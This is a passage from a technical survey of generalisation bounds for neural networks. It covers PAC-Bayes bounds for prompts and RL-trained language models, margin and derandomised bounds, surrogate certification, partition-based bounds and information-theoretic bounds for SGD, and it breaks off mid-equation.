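We can adapt a fixed pretrained model with very few bits by choosing its prompts. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) applied PAC-Bayes bounds to CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors. Given a short prompt for each class, CLIP assigns an image to the class whose prompt vector is closest to the image's vector. Their search builds the prompts word by word to minimise training error.

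Akinwande and colleagues use a language model as the prior over prompts, so the KL divergence is the sum of $-\ln p$ over the prompts' tokens, and natural phrases add little to it. Under a uniform prior, with ten-token prompts, 1,000 classes and a vocabulary of 50,000, the KL divergence would be about 108,000 nats, which would add about 21 percentage points to the bound on the 1.28 million images of ImageNet. With the language-model prior, the error bound was 32% on ImageNet, within 6 percentage points of the test error, and 6.3% on CIFAR-10.

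Most people who write prompts have far fewer examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech, with at most a few hundred labelled comments. They made the prior more specific by conditioning the language model on a statement that the next text would be a prompt for this task. This reduced the negative log-probability of the handwritten prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?" from 39.6 to 26.9 nats.

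Madras and colleagues then searched for the prompt with the lowest bound and found "Is this hate speech?", which has a complexity of 17.4 nats. Its test error was 11.2%, and its bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence. Searching for accuracy alone produced a long definition with a complexity of 83.3 nats. This prompt had a lower training error, but its test error was 14.1% and its bound was vacuous. The 46.8% bound is nonvacuous despite using very little data, but it is only slightly below the 50% error expected from tossing a coin.

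### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Companies now train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. In July 2026, Zhu, Alur and Kang published compression bounds for models trained this way in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. These models draw each token at random, so the same model may solve a problem once and fail the next time, whereas the usual compression bound assumes that a fixed model has a fixed loss on each example.

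They solve this by drawing the randomness separately from the model. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. They divide the scores by the sampling temperature, add an independent Gumbel random number to each, and pick the token with the largest total. This gives every token the same probability as ordinary sampling. The answer is now a deterministic function of the problem, the model and the random numbers, and the distribution of the random numbers does not depend on the model.

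Suppose there are $n$ training problems and the model answers each $k$ times. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model that the code can describe has a true accuracy of at least its measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln2+2\ln L+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $1/\sqrt k$ accounts for the sampling noise, and we can reduce it by drawing more answers.

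To keep $L$ small, Zhu and colleagues train twice. They first train a teacher by adapting Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and ordinary LoRA. They then train a student, which is the same base model with a far smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. This adapter has 16 trainable parameters at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in all. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's predictions provide a training signal at every token. Finally, they round the adapter's parameters to five levels. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning gave guarantees 15 percentage points lower on average.

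They measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training problems with 64 answers each, which adds 2.2 percentage points to the penalty. The last column of the table follows from their formula with $\delta=0.05$.

| Task | Training problems | Adapter (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
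| Writing database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy. It is also 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so the theorem guarantees that the student learned something in training that carries over to new problems of the same kind. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy.

A held-out test would have given a better guarantee here too. Keeping 4,096 of the 456,285 mathematics problems out of training would hardly have affected the student, and testing on them would have given a guarantee within about 1.9 percentage points of the test result, at the same confidence level. The same test would also have worked for the teacher.

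### What costs bits and what is free

The description must contain everything needed to rebuild the model, except what was fixed before seeing the data. Zhu and colleagues' description includes the level assigned to each of the 3,984 numbers, the values of the five levels at 16 bits each, and 4 bits to record which of ten possible numbers of levels was chosen. The adapter's position and size and the seed for its random matrices add no bits because they were fixed in advance. Keeping the best of 1,000 seeds would add 10 bits.

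As with any PAC-Bayes bound, the search that produced the student adds nothing to the bound. The teacher's much larger adapter, the distillation and the choice of learning rate do not appear in it, and training may even use a different reward from the one the bound covers.

The penalty also leaves out the bits needed to describe the pretrained model. Counting its 4 billion weights at 16 bits each would raise the penalty on the mathematics problems to about 25,000 percentage points. But the guarantee is valid only if the pretraining data did not include the examples used to compute the bound. Some of the general-knowledge problems come from ARC and MMLU, public collections that are years older than Qwen3.5, so its pretraining data may have included them.

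The guarantees cover only the compressed models, not the ordinary GPT-2 model, the teacher or the full-precision LLaMA2 models. *Bound to Disagree* extends such guarantees to an uncompressed network by measuring how often it disagrees with its compressed version on fresh examples.

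## From a random or compressed network to the one SGD returned

People who deploy a network usually want a guarantee for the exact weights that SGD returned. The bounds so far cover a compressed network or the average over many noisy ones. A distribution that puts all its mass on one weight vector has infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior, so the standard PAC-Bayes theorem gives no finite bound for it. Adding noise around the trained weights makes the divergence finite, but it grows as the noise shrinks.

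A bound on the average risk also limits how many individual networks can have a high risk. Dziugaite and Roy bounded the average risk at 16.1%, so at least half of the networks drawn from their posterior have a risk of at most 32.2%, but the SGD solution might not be one of them.

We could also take a majority vote over the random networks. In a two-class problem, the vote is wrong only when at least half of the networks, weighted by the posterior, are wrong, so its risk is at most twice their average risk. *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* (Leblanc and Germain, 2025) improves on popular bounds for single classifiers by up to a factor of two, sometimes with a loss of accuracy. However, its main application is to majority votes, and a majority vote is a different predictor from the network that SGD returned.

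### A guarantee for one draw

A disintegrated bound covers a single network drawn from the posterior. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) traces the idea to Catoni's monograph and to work by Blanchard and Fleuret, both from 2007.

The proof needs only a small change to the one for the binary KL bound. Fix in advance the algorithm that turns a training set $S$ into a posterior $Q_S$ with density $q_S$. Draw a training set, then draw one weight vector $w$ from $Q_S$. Multiplying by $p(w)/q_S(w)$ turns an average over the posterior into an average over the prior, so

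$$\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_S}\left[\frac{p(w)}{q_S(w)}\,e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))}\right]\le\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R(w)\|R(w))}\le2\sqrt n.$$

The last step is Maurer's inequality. Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the training set and the draw of $w$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat R(w)\,\|\,R(w)\right)\le\frac1n\left(\ln\frac{q_S(w)}{p(w)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right).$$

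The logarithm of a density ratio at one point now replaces the KL divergence. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) calls this the disintegrated KL divergence and notes that it depends only on the sampled predictor and the data. Its average over $Q_S$ is the ordinary KL divergence, and for Gaussians with equal variances its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P)}$. When the KL divergence is 2,400 nats, the standard deviation is about 69 nats. With 55,000 examples and no training errors, a typical draw therefore changes the 4.3% limit by only about 0.1 percentage points.

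*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) replaces the logarithm with a Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$, which is the same for every draw, and applies the result to neural networks. For Gaussians with equal variances, this divergence is $\alpha$ times the KL divergence, so it is twice the KL divergence at order 2.

Disintegrated bounds hold only for the posterior that the chosen algorithm produces, rather than for every $Q$ at once. We also have to use the noisy network we drew, rather than the SGD solution. Dziugaite and Roy's random networks had an average test error of 3.4%, while the SGD solution had 1.8%. We could avoid the noise by treating SGD itself as the random draw, but we would then need the probability density of SGD's final weights, which nobody can calculate for a real network.

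### Margins and noise in the weights

Another approach is to choose noise so small that it can't change any confident prediction. John Langford and John Shawe-Taylor used this argument for linear classifiers in 2002. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) extended it to deep networks.

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the highest-scoring class. The margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. Let $\hat R_\gamma(w)$ be the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, so $\hat R_0$ is the ordinary training error if ties count as errors.

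Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, adding random noise $u$ to the weights changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. Let $\tilde Q$ be the noise distribution conditioned on this event. Under $\tilde Q$, every margin changes by less than $\gamma/2$, so every noisy network has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on any input that the original network misclassifies. Similarly, if a noisy network has a margin of at most $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the original has a margin below $\gamma$. Applying PAC-Bayes to the noisy networks at margin $\gamma/2$ therefore bounds the true risk of the original network in terms of $\hat R_\gamma(w)$.

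Discarding up to half of the noise raises the KL divergence to at most $2(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\|P)+\ln2)$, where $\mathrm{KL}(w+u\|P)$ is the divergence before the restriction. The published bound is

$$R(w)\le\hat R_\gamma(w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\|P)+\ln(6n/\delta)}{n-1}}.$$

In principle, this conversion need not loosen the bound much. With a divergence of 2,400 nats, 55,000 examples and every training margin above $\gamma$, putting the doubled divergence into the binary KL bound gives an error bound of 8.4%, compared with 4.3% for the random network. The published formula has looser constants and gives 84%. The main difficulty is that the noise must be tiny.

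*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur's thesis, divides the rest of the proof into two steps: find the largest noise that the margin allows, then compute the KL divergence for that noise. The spectral norm $\|W\|_2$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. In a ReLU network with $L$ weight matrices and inputs of length at most $B$, a disturbance in one layer can grow by at most the spectral norms of the layers after it. If the noise $U_l$ in each layer has spectral norm at most $\|W_l\|_2/L$, the output changes by at most

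$$eB\left(\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2\right)\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}.$$

Rescaling whole layers doesn't change a ReLU network's function, so we can give every layer the same spectral norm $\beta$. With $k$ units in each layer and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every weight, the condition on the scores holds if

$$\sigma=\frac{\gamma}{4eBL\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{2k\ln(4Lk)}}.$$

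Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro use a Gaussian prior centred at zero with the same variance. Its KL divergence is $\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $\|W_l\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in layer $l$. Centring the prior at the initial weights would put the squared distance from initialisation in place of this sum. Since $\beta$ depends on the training data, they also take a union bound over a grid of values for it. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the theorem limits the gap between $R(w)$ and $\hat R_\gamma(w)$ to

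$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2k\ln(Lk)}{\gamma^2n}\;\prod_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_2^2\;\sum_{l=1}^L\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{\|W_l\|_2^2}}.$$

Rescaling whole layers leaves this expression unchanged, so it avoids part of Dinh and colleagues' objection to flatness.

### Why the margin bound is vacuous

Three 600 by 600 weight matrices with random entries of standard deviation 0.04, as in the initialisation of the MNIST network, each have a spectral norm of about 2. If the inputs have length at most 10 and every training example has a margin above 10, the formula allows noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00007, about 540 times smaller than that of the weights. The KL divergence is then about 160 billion nats, and with 55,000 examples the bound on the error rate is around 670,000%. If we centred the prior at the initial weights and training moved them by only a tenth of their size, the divergence would be a hundred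 times smaller, but the bound would still be about 67,000%.

The noise must be safe for every input of the permitted norm, including inputs that never occur, and the proof assumes that each layer amplifies the disturbance as much as it can. Real images rarely come close to this worst case. Dziugaite and Roy measured how noise affects the error on the training images, which is why their posterior could be so much wider.

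Other norm-based bounds have similar problems, and some grow with the number of training examples. *Bound to Disagree* evaluates a norm-based bound that does not come from PAC-Bayes. The bound was about 300 million per cent for a small convolutional network (CNN) on MNIST and about $4\times10^{21}$ per cent for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10. One reason is that larger weights keep lowering the cross-entropy loss.

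*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that every weight receive the same amount of noise. It uses a sensitivity matrix to describe how strongly noise in each direction affects the network's outputs, then finds the Gaussian noise that minimises the KL divergence subject to a limit on the change in the outputs. Directions that affect the outputs less can then have more noise. Choosing a matrix that fits the architecture, such as a convolutional or residual network, gives bounds comparable to or tighter than earlier ones. But the limit must still hold for every input up to a given length, so these bounds keep much of the worst-case reasoning that makes the earlier ones so loose.

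### Smooth losses instead of margins

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, avoid margins altogether. Let $\bar w$ be the posterior's mean, which can be the SGD solution. For any loss,

$$R(\bar w)-\hat R(\bar w)=\left(\mathbb{E}_QR-\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R\right)+\left(R(\bar w)-\mathbb{E}_QR\right)-\left(\hat R(\bar w)-\mathbb{E}_Q\hat R\right).$$

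PAC-Bayes bounds the first bracket. The other two are Jensen gaps, the differences between the loss at the mean and the mean loss, one on the true distribution and one on the training data. Removing the randomness changes the generalisation gap by exactly the difference between these two Jensen gaps.

For a smooth loss, a Jensen gap is roughly $-\frac12\sigma^2$ times the total curvature of the loss, so the gaps on training data and on new data nearly cancel when the loss is about equally curved on both. With $\sigma^2=0.001$ and a total curvature of 103 on the training set and 100 on the true distribution, the gaps differ by 0.0015. We can't measure the curvature on the true distribution, so Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound this difference for all weight vectors within a given distance of zero. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random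 signs. Their bound on the difference depends on the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

An earlier method by Banerjee and colleagues (2020) left an error term that did not shrink with more data. The new bounds can also use the loss that SGD minimises, whereas the margin loss has no useful gradient. The theory assumes that the network and the loss are smooth, so it doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks or the 0–1 loss. The KL divergence also remains in the bound, and reducing $\sigma$ to shrink the Jensen gaps makes it larger. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compare their bound with a margin bound on networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. For deeper networks on CIFAR-10, they use the derivatives to design a regulariser.

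### Certifying a network through a simpler one

In *Bound to Disagree*, Mathieu Bazinet, Valentina Zantedeschi and Pascal Germain leave the trained network alone and certify a simpler one, the surrogate. If the target network $f$ is wrong on an example and the surrogate $h$ is right, the two must have predicted different labels. Therefore

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr\left(f(x)\ne h(x)\right).$$

Any valid bound on $R(h)$ can be used. Measuring disagreement between the two networks requires no labels, so we can count it on $m$ unlabelled examples and apply the binomial test-set bound to the count. The sum of the two bounds is an upper bound on the target network's true risk, whatever the network's size and however SGD trained it. Neither network may have been trained on the unlabelled examples, unless a further correction accounts for this.

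The table gives the resulting bounds on the error rate, in per cent and at 99% confidence, averaged over five runs. The test error was 0.50% for the CNN and 5.84% for ResNet18.

| How the surrogate was certified | CNN, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Model compression | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83 | 28.13 |
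| Best non-random subset | 21.50 | 81.72 |

Pick-To-Learn and the non-random subsets rely on sample compression. If we can rebuild a network by training on a few selected examples, those examples describe the network, and the bound includes a penalty that grows with their number. A random subset needs no such penalty, because the examples left out are an ordinary test set. The best results in the table therefore come from testing the surrogate on held-out data.

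Most of the compression and PAC-Bayes surrogates' accuracy also comes from pretraining on part of the data. The PAC-Bayes posteriors were only 4.7 nats from their priors on MNIST and 1.6 nats on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the compressed adapter took up about 0.03 KB and improved the pretrained network little, if at all.

For the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate, the certificate was 20.2% and disagreement added 14.9 points, giving a total of 35.1%. Better statistics could not remove most of this total. Two networks must disagree at least as often as their error rates differ, so the total cannot fall below $2R(h)-R(f)$, which is about 24% given the surrogate's test error $R(h)$ of 14.95%. To get a tight bound for an accurate network, we need a surrogate that is nearly as accurate and still easy to certify.

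The experiments set aside a fifth of the remaining training images as the unlabelled set, about 9,000 for CIFAR-10. These images did have labels, and using them would have given a test-set bound of about 6.4% at ResNet18's test error, far below 17.4%. The method makes more sense where inputs are plentiful and labels are expensive.

Bazinet and colleagues also certified two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. The surrogates learned partly from the target's predictions on the unlabelled reviews. To correct for this, the bound includes the surrogate's description length twice, once for its risk and once for its disagreement with the target. The results are for the Huber loss, a smooth measure of the error in the predicted probabilities, whose maximum possible value here is 0.18.

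| Target | Target's test loss | Surrogate's test loss | Surrogate's bound | Target's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| GPT-2 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.052 | 0.152 |

Both bounds are below the maximum, but only the DistilBERT bound is below 0.08, the loss of a model that always gives each class a probability of one half. Bazinet and colleagues also report error-rate bounds below 50% for both DistilBERT and GPT-2.

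The disagreement bound is useful on its own when someone replaces a model with a smaller version. Rounding the weights of either language model to 4 bits changed its true error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. Neither the original nor the rounded version was small enough for a nonvacuous compression bound, but the disagreement bound limits only the difference between their error rates.

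### The dispute over partition-based bounds

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, report bounds that apply directly to trained networks, without a surrogate, compression or noise. Their method, which is not PAC-Bayesian, divides the input space into $K$ regions and adds a penalty to the training error. The penalty depends on how many training examples fall into each region, but not on the network.

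The first version of the paper covered 32 networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The table shows errors and bounds, in per cent, for four of them, with $K=200$ and 95% confidence.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 11.7 | 21.2 | 30.2 | 57.9 |
| ConvNext Large | 197.8 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 40.5 |
| ViT H 14 | 632.0 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 46.6 |
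| RegNet Y 128GF | 644.8 | 5.6 | 11.8 | 42.2 |

In every row, the bound is the training error plus a penalty of 36.7 points. Tuning the settings lowered the penalty to 33.0 points. The revised version reports a certificate of 30% for a vision transformer with a validation error of 20%.

*Bound to Disagree* nevertheless classifies partition-based bounds as vacuous. For the same 0–1 loss, Bazinet and colleagues obtained bounds of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%. The results differ mainly because the datasets differ in size. Their MNIST network had about 43,000 training images, a thirtieth of the number in ImageNet. With 20 equally filled regions and their 99% confidence level, the formula gives a penalty of about 85 percentage points at that size, close to what they found. Their confidence level and their correction for trying 24 combinations of settings also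 contributed to the difference.

Bazinet and colleagues also objected that Than and Phan's first version found the regions by clustering the training images, although the theorem requires a partition fixed in advance. They clustered the separate unlabelled images instead, which is valid and gave almost identical values. Randomly placed regions, the only valid choice without extra data, gave vacuous bounds. Than and Phan's revised version uses partitions that don't depend on the training set.

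This revision leaves a more serious problem, which makes the theorem false as stated. The theorem allows the network to depend on the training data, but its penalty ignores the labels. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had a training error of 4.8% on ImageNet with random labels. The theorem would add 36.7 points and limit the network's true error to 41.5%, but no network can have a true error below 99.9% when 1,000 labels are assigned at random.

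Than and Phan's proof conditions on the trained network and then wrongly treats the training examples in each region as fresh draws, so that their expected loss equals the network's true loss in that region. This is correct for a network chosen without the training data, but not for one that SGD has fitted to that data.

The reported numbers are below 100%, but they don't guarantee anything about networks trained on the images used in the calculation. For a network fixed beforehand, the square-root test-set bound on 1.28 million images would add only 0.1 percentage points to the measured error at the same confidence level.

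## Bounds that follow the path of SGD

The PAC-Bayes bounds discussed so far do not depend on how training reached the final weights. Another group of bounds adds up a term for every update, so the total depends on the step size, batch size and number of steps. Most of these bounds limit the generalisation gap averaged over training sets, rather than the gap of one trained network.

### Mutual information

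Let $Q_S$ be the distribution of the final weights when an algorithm trains on $S$. The oracle prior $P^*$, the average of $Q_S$ over all training sets, gives the smallest average KL divergence. To see what that minimum is, draw a training set with density $p(S)$ and then weights from $Q_S$. The joint density is $p(S)\,q_S(w)$, and if the weights were independent of the data it would be $p(S)\,p^*(w)$. The KL divergence between the two is

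$$I(W;S)=\mathbb{E}\ln\frac{p(S)\,q_S(w)}{p(S)\,p^*(w)}=\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P^*),$$

which is the definition of the mutual information between weights and data. It is zero for an algorithm that ignores its data, and at most $\ln M$ for one that picks among $M$ predictors.

Catoni's proof gives a bound on the expected gap if we take averages instead of applying Markov's inequality. For each training set, the change of measure gives

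$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{Q_S}R-\mathbb{E}_{Q_S}\hat R\right)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q_S\|P^*)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{P^*}e^{\lambda(R-\hat R)}.$$

Averaging over $S$ turns the divergence into $I(W;S)$. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the last term is at most $\lambda^2/(8n)$. The mutual information is a fixed number, which means we can use the best $\lambda$ without a correction:

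$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\mathbb{E}_{Q_S}R-\mathbb{E}_{Q_S}\hat R\right]\le\sqrt{\frac{I(W;S)}{2n}}.$$

This bound has no $\delta$ because it holds only on average over training sets. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, call such results MAC-Bayesian, for "mean approximately correct". They derive both PAC-Bayesian and MAC-Bayesian bounds from a single inequality. If $X$ is the gap, $Y$ a candidate bound and $\mathbb{E}\,e^{c(X-Y)}\le1$ for some $c>0$, then $X\le Y+\ln(1/\delta)/c$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and also $\mathbb{E}X\le\mathbb{E}Y$.

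A bound on the expected gap is less informative about the network we have. An algorithm whose gap is zero on 98% of training sets and 50 points on the other 2% has an expected gap of one point, and we can't tell from the bound which kind of training set we drew. Mutual information also depends on the unknown distribution $D$, so we can't calculate it from one training set.

### The cost of a noisy step

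Langevin dynamics, which Dziugaite and Roy used to train private priors, adds Gaussian noise to each SGD step:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim N(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $g_t$ is the minibatch gradient. The distribution of the final weights is intractable, but given $w_t$ and the minibatch, the next weights are Gaussian with mean $w_t-\eta g_t$. For the prior, take a second process with the same initial distribution and the same noise. In place of $g_t$ it uses a prediction $\hat g_t$, which may depend on the current weights but not on the training data.

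The density of a whole path is a product of one factor per step, so the logarithm of the ratio of two path densities is a sum. This is the chain rule for KL divergence. Leaving out the intermediate weights can't increase the divergence, so the divergence between the final weights is at most this sum. At each step we compare two Gaussians with the same variance whose means differ by $\eta(g_t-\hat g_t)$. The Gaussian formula then gives

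$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_T\|P_T)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\eta^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g_t-\hat g_t\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Each step adds to the KL divergence the squared difference between the actual and the predicted update, divided by twice the noise variance. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient difference of length 1 and noise of standard deviation 0.01 on every weight, each step adds $0.01/0.0002=50$ nats, so 1,000 steps add 50,000. With 50,000 training examples, the bound on the expected generalisation gap is then $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 71 percentage points, which is vacuous for two classes and close to useless for ten. The 600-unit MNIST network trained for 11,000 steps, which at the same rate would add 550,000 nats.

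More noise reduces how much each step adds to the bound but interferes with training. Over 1,000 steps, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.32 per weight, unless the gradients counteract it. That is eight times the standard deviation of the MNIST network's initial weights.

Ankit Pensia, Varun Jog and Po-Ling Loh introduced this step-by-step analysis in 2018. They replaced the gradient difference with a Lipschitz constant, which is the largest gradient that could occur anywhere. For a deep network, this constant is very large or infinite.

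### Predicting gradients from part of the data

In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) greatly improved the predictions by using a prior learned from part of the data. They choose $m$ of the $n$ training examples at random and hide the rest. The prediction $\hat g_t$ may use only these $m$ examples and the list of which examples go into each minibatch. It uses the exact gradients of the visible examples in a minibatch and replaces the gradient of each hidden example with the average gradient over the $m$ examples.

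The best choice was $m=n-1$, which leaves one example hidden. The prediction is then exact except when the minibatch contains that example, which happens once in 550 steps for 55,000 images and minibatches of 100. But the divergence is divided by 1, the number of hidden examples, instead of by $n$. For the 0–1 loss, the expected gap is at most the average of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$.

In the example above, suppose that individual gradients differ from the average gradient by about 10, so that the gradients of minibatches of 100 differ from it by 1. The hidden example has a weight of 1/100 in its minibatch, so the prediction is off by 0.1 and the step adds 0.5 nats. Training goes through the 50,000 examples twice in 1,000 steps, which adds 1 nat in total, and the bound is again 71 points. Hiding one example therefore doesn't make the bound smaller by itself. Its advantage is that we can compute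 the prediction from training examples, whereas we can't compute the gradient of the true risk.

An earlier bound by Wenlong Mou and colleagues in effect uses zero as its prediction of the gradient, so its penalty term depends on the squared length of the whole gradient. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Negrea and colleagues found that their squared prediction errors were 100 to 10,000 times smaller than the squared gradients. Because the bounds take a square root, this makes their bound 10 to 100 times smaller.

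They also estimated the bound itself by simulation for a small convolutional network on MNIST. It stayed nonvacuous for many more epochs than the earlier bound. But it was tightest with small steps and large noise, settings that make a very low training error hard to reach. After five epochs, a run with less noise had a training error of 3.21% and a gap of 0.9 points, while a noisier run had 5.18% and 0.16 points.

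The method requires neither smoothness nor a limit on the step size. It also has a high-probability version, but the denominator contains $n-m-1$, which is zero when only one example is hidden. A guarantee for a particular training set therefore requires hiding many more examples, which makes the predictions worse.

### Why the derivation fails for ordinary SGD

Ordinary SGD has $\sigma=0$, so a step adds an infinite amount to the KL term. Even at $\sigma=0.0001$, a step in the example above would add 500,000 nats.

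The random choice of minibatch cannot replace the added noise. Given the current weights and the training set, only finitely many minibatches are possible, so the next weights can take only finitely many values, and their divergence from any Gaussian prior is infinite. Treating minibatch noise as approximately Gaussian doesn't solve the problem, because every minibatch gradient is a combination of the gradients of the $n$ training examples. For the MNIST network, these gradients span at most 55,000 of the 471,000 dimensions, leaving at least 416,000 without noise.

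Conditional mutual information is a version of mutual information that is always finite. It is defined for $n$ pairs of examples, where a coin toss for each pair decides which of the two is used for training. It measures how much information the weights give about the tosses when all $2n$ examples are known. The $n$ tosses contain $n\ln2$ nats, so it can't exceed about 0.69 nats per training example. If the weights determine every toss, it reaches this limit and the generalisation bound is finite but vacuous.

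### Noise that exists only in the proof

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave SGD unchanged and define a noisy copy of its path:

$$\tilde w_{t+1}=\tilde w_t-\eta\,g_t(w_t)+\varepsilon_t.$$

The copy never has to be run. It uses the gradients that SGD computed at the original weights $w_t$, so it always equals those weights plus the accumulated noise. Its mutual information with the data is finite, which bounds its expected gap. To bound the real network's gap, we add the difference between the two gaps. Lemire Paquin and colleagues use the same correction for derandomisation. It is small if the noise changes the training loss and the true risk by similar amounts.

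For a loss between 0 and 1 and constant $\eta$ and $\sigma$, the expected gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[V_t+\Gamma_t\right]}+\left|\text{expected correction}\right|.$$

Here $V_t$ is the average squared distance between the minibatch gradient and the gradient of the true risk at $w_t$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the average squared change in the gradient of the true risk when we add the accumulated noise to $w_t$. $\Gamma_t$ appears because the noisy copy of $w_t$ doesn't determine the exact point where SGD computed its gradient. The bound holds for every noise level fixed in advance, so we can use the level that gives the smallest bound without retraining the network.

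The same trade-off as in Langevin dynamics remains, but it is now between the two terms of the bound. Suppose the correction is small only if the accumulated noise is at most 0.01 per weight. Over 1,000 steps, that allows noise of about 0.0003 per step. With the same step size and gradient difference as before, the square root is then about 4,500%, even if $\Gamma_t=0$. Raising the noise to 0.01 per step reduces it to 141%, but the network must then tolerate noise of 0.32 on every weight. For some convex problems no noise level helps, because any accurate learner must retain an amount of information that grows with the number of weights, as *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) proves.

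The theorem requires a differentiable loss and a step-size schedule chosen independently of the data. To derive how fast the bound shrinks with the number of examples $n$, Neu and colleagues also assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate everywhere, which ReLU networks violate, and that training uses each example once. With small minibatches, the bound does not shrink at the classical step size of order $1/\sqrt n$, but shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$ at a step size of order $1/n$. If the minibatch size and the number of steps are both of order $\sqrt n$, and the step size is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the bound shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

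The bound improves with larger minibatches, although in practice these often lead to worse generalisation. Neu and colleagues did not compute the bound's value for a network, and they called their work "a mere first step". They also pointed out that the work does not explain why SGD should follow paths on which these quantities are small.

### Shifting the weights along flat directions

*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) reports the best numerical results for ordinary SGD. It first tests a tighter version of the previous bound, published by Ziqiao Wang and Yongyi Mao in 2022. With smaller minibatches, the actual generalisation gap for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 fell, but the bound rose.

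They solve this by shifting the final weights before adding the imaginary noise. Training on different datasets gives weights scattered around an average. If we could move every run's weights to that average, they would contain no information about the data, and the information term in the bound would be zero. The shift is mostly along flat directions, to limit its effect on the loss. It may depend on anything in the training run, including the data and the final weights, and they call the shifted path the "omniscient trajectory". The bound then includes a penalty for any difference between the shift's effects on the training loss and on the true risk.

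The scatter term was about 1 in Wang and Mao's version of the bound and about 0.01 in a version by Neu and colleagues that uses only the final weights, where noise from different steps partly cancels. After the shift it was about $10^{-8}$. Peng and colleagues describe the resulting bound as "only a few percentages looser than the truth", and it changed with the actual gap when they varied the batch size, weight decay or amount of label noise.

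This tightness is less impressive than it sounds. If $u$ is the shift, then

$$\text{gap}(w)=\text{gap}(w+u)+\left[\text{gap}(w)-\text{gap}(w+u)\right],$$

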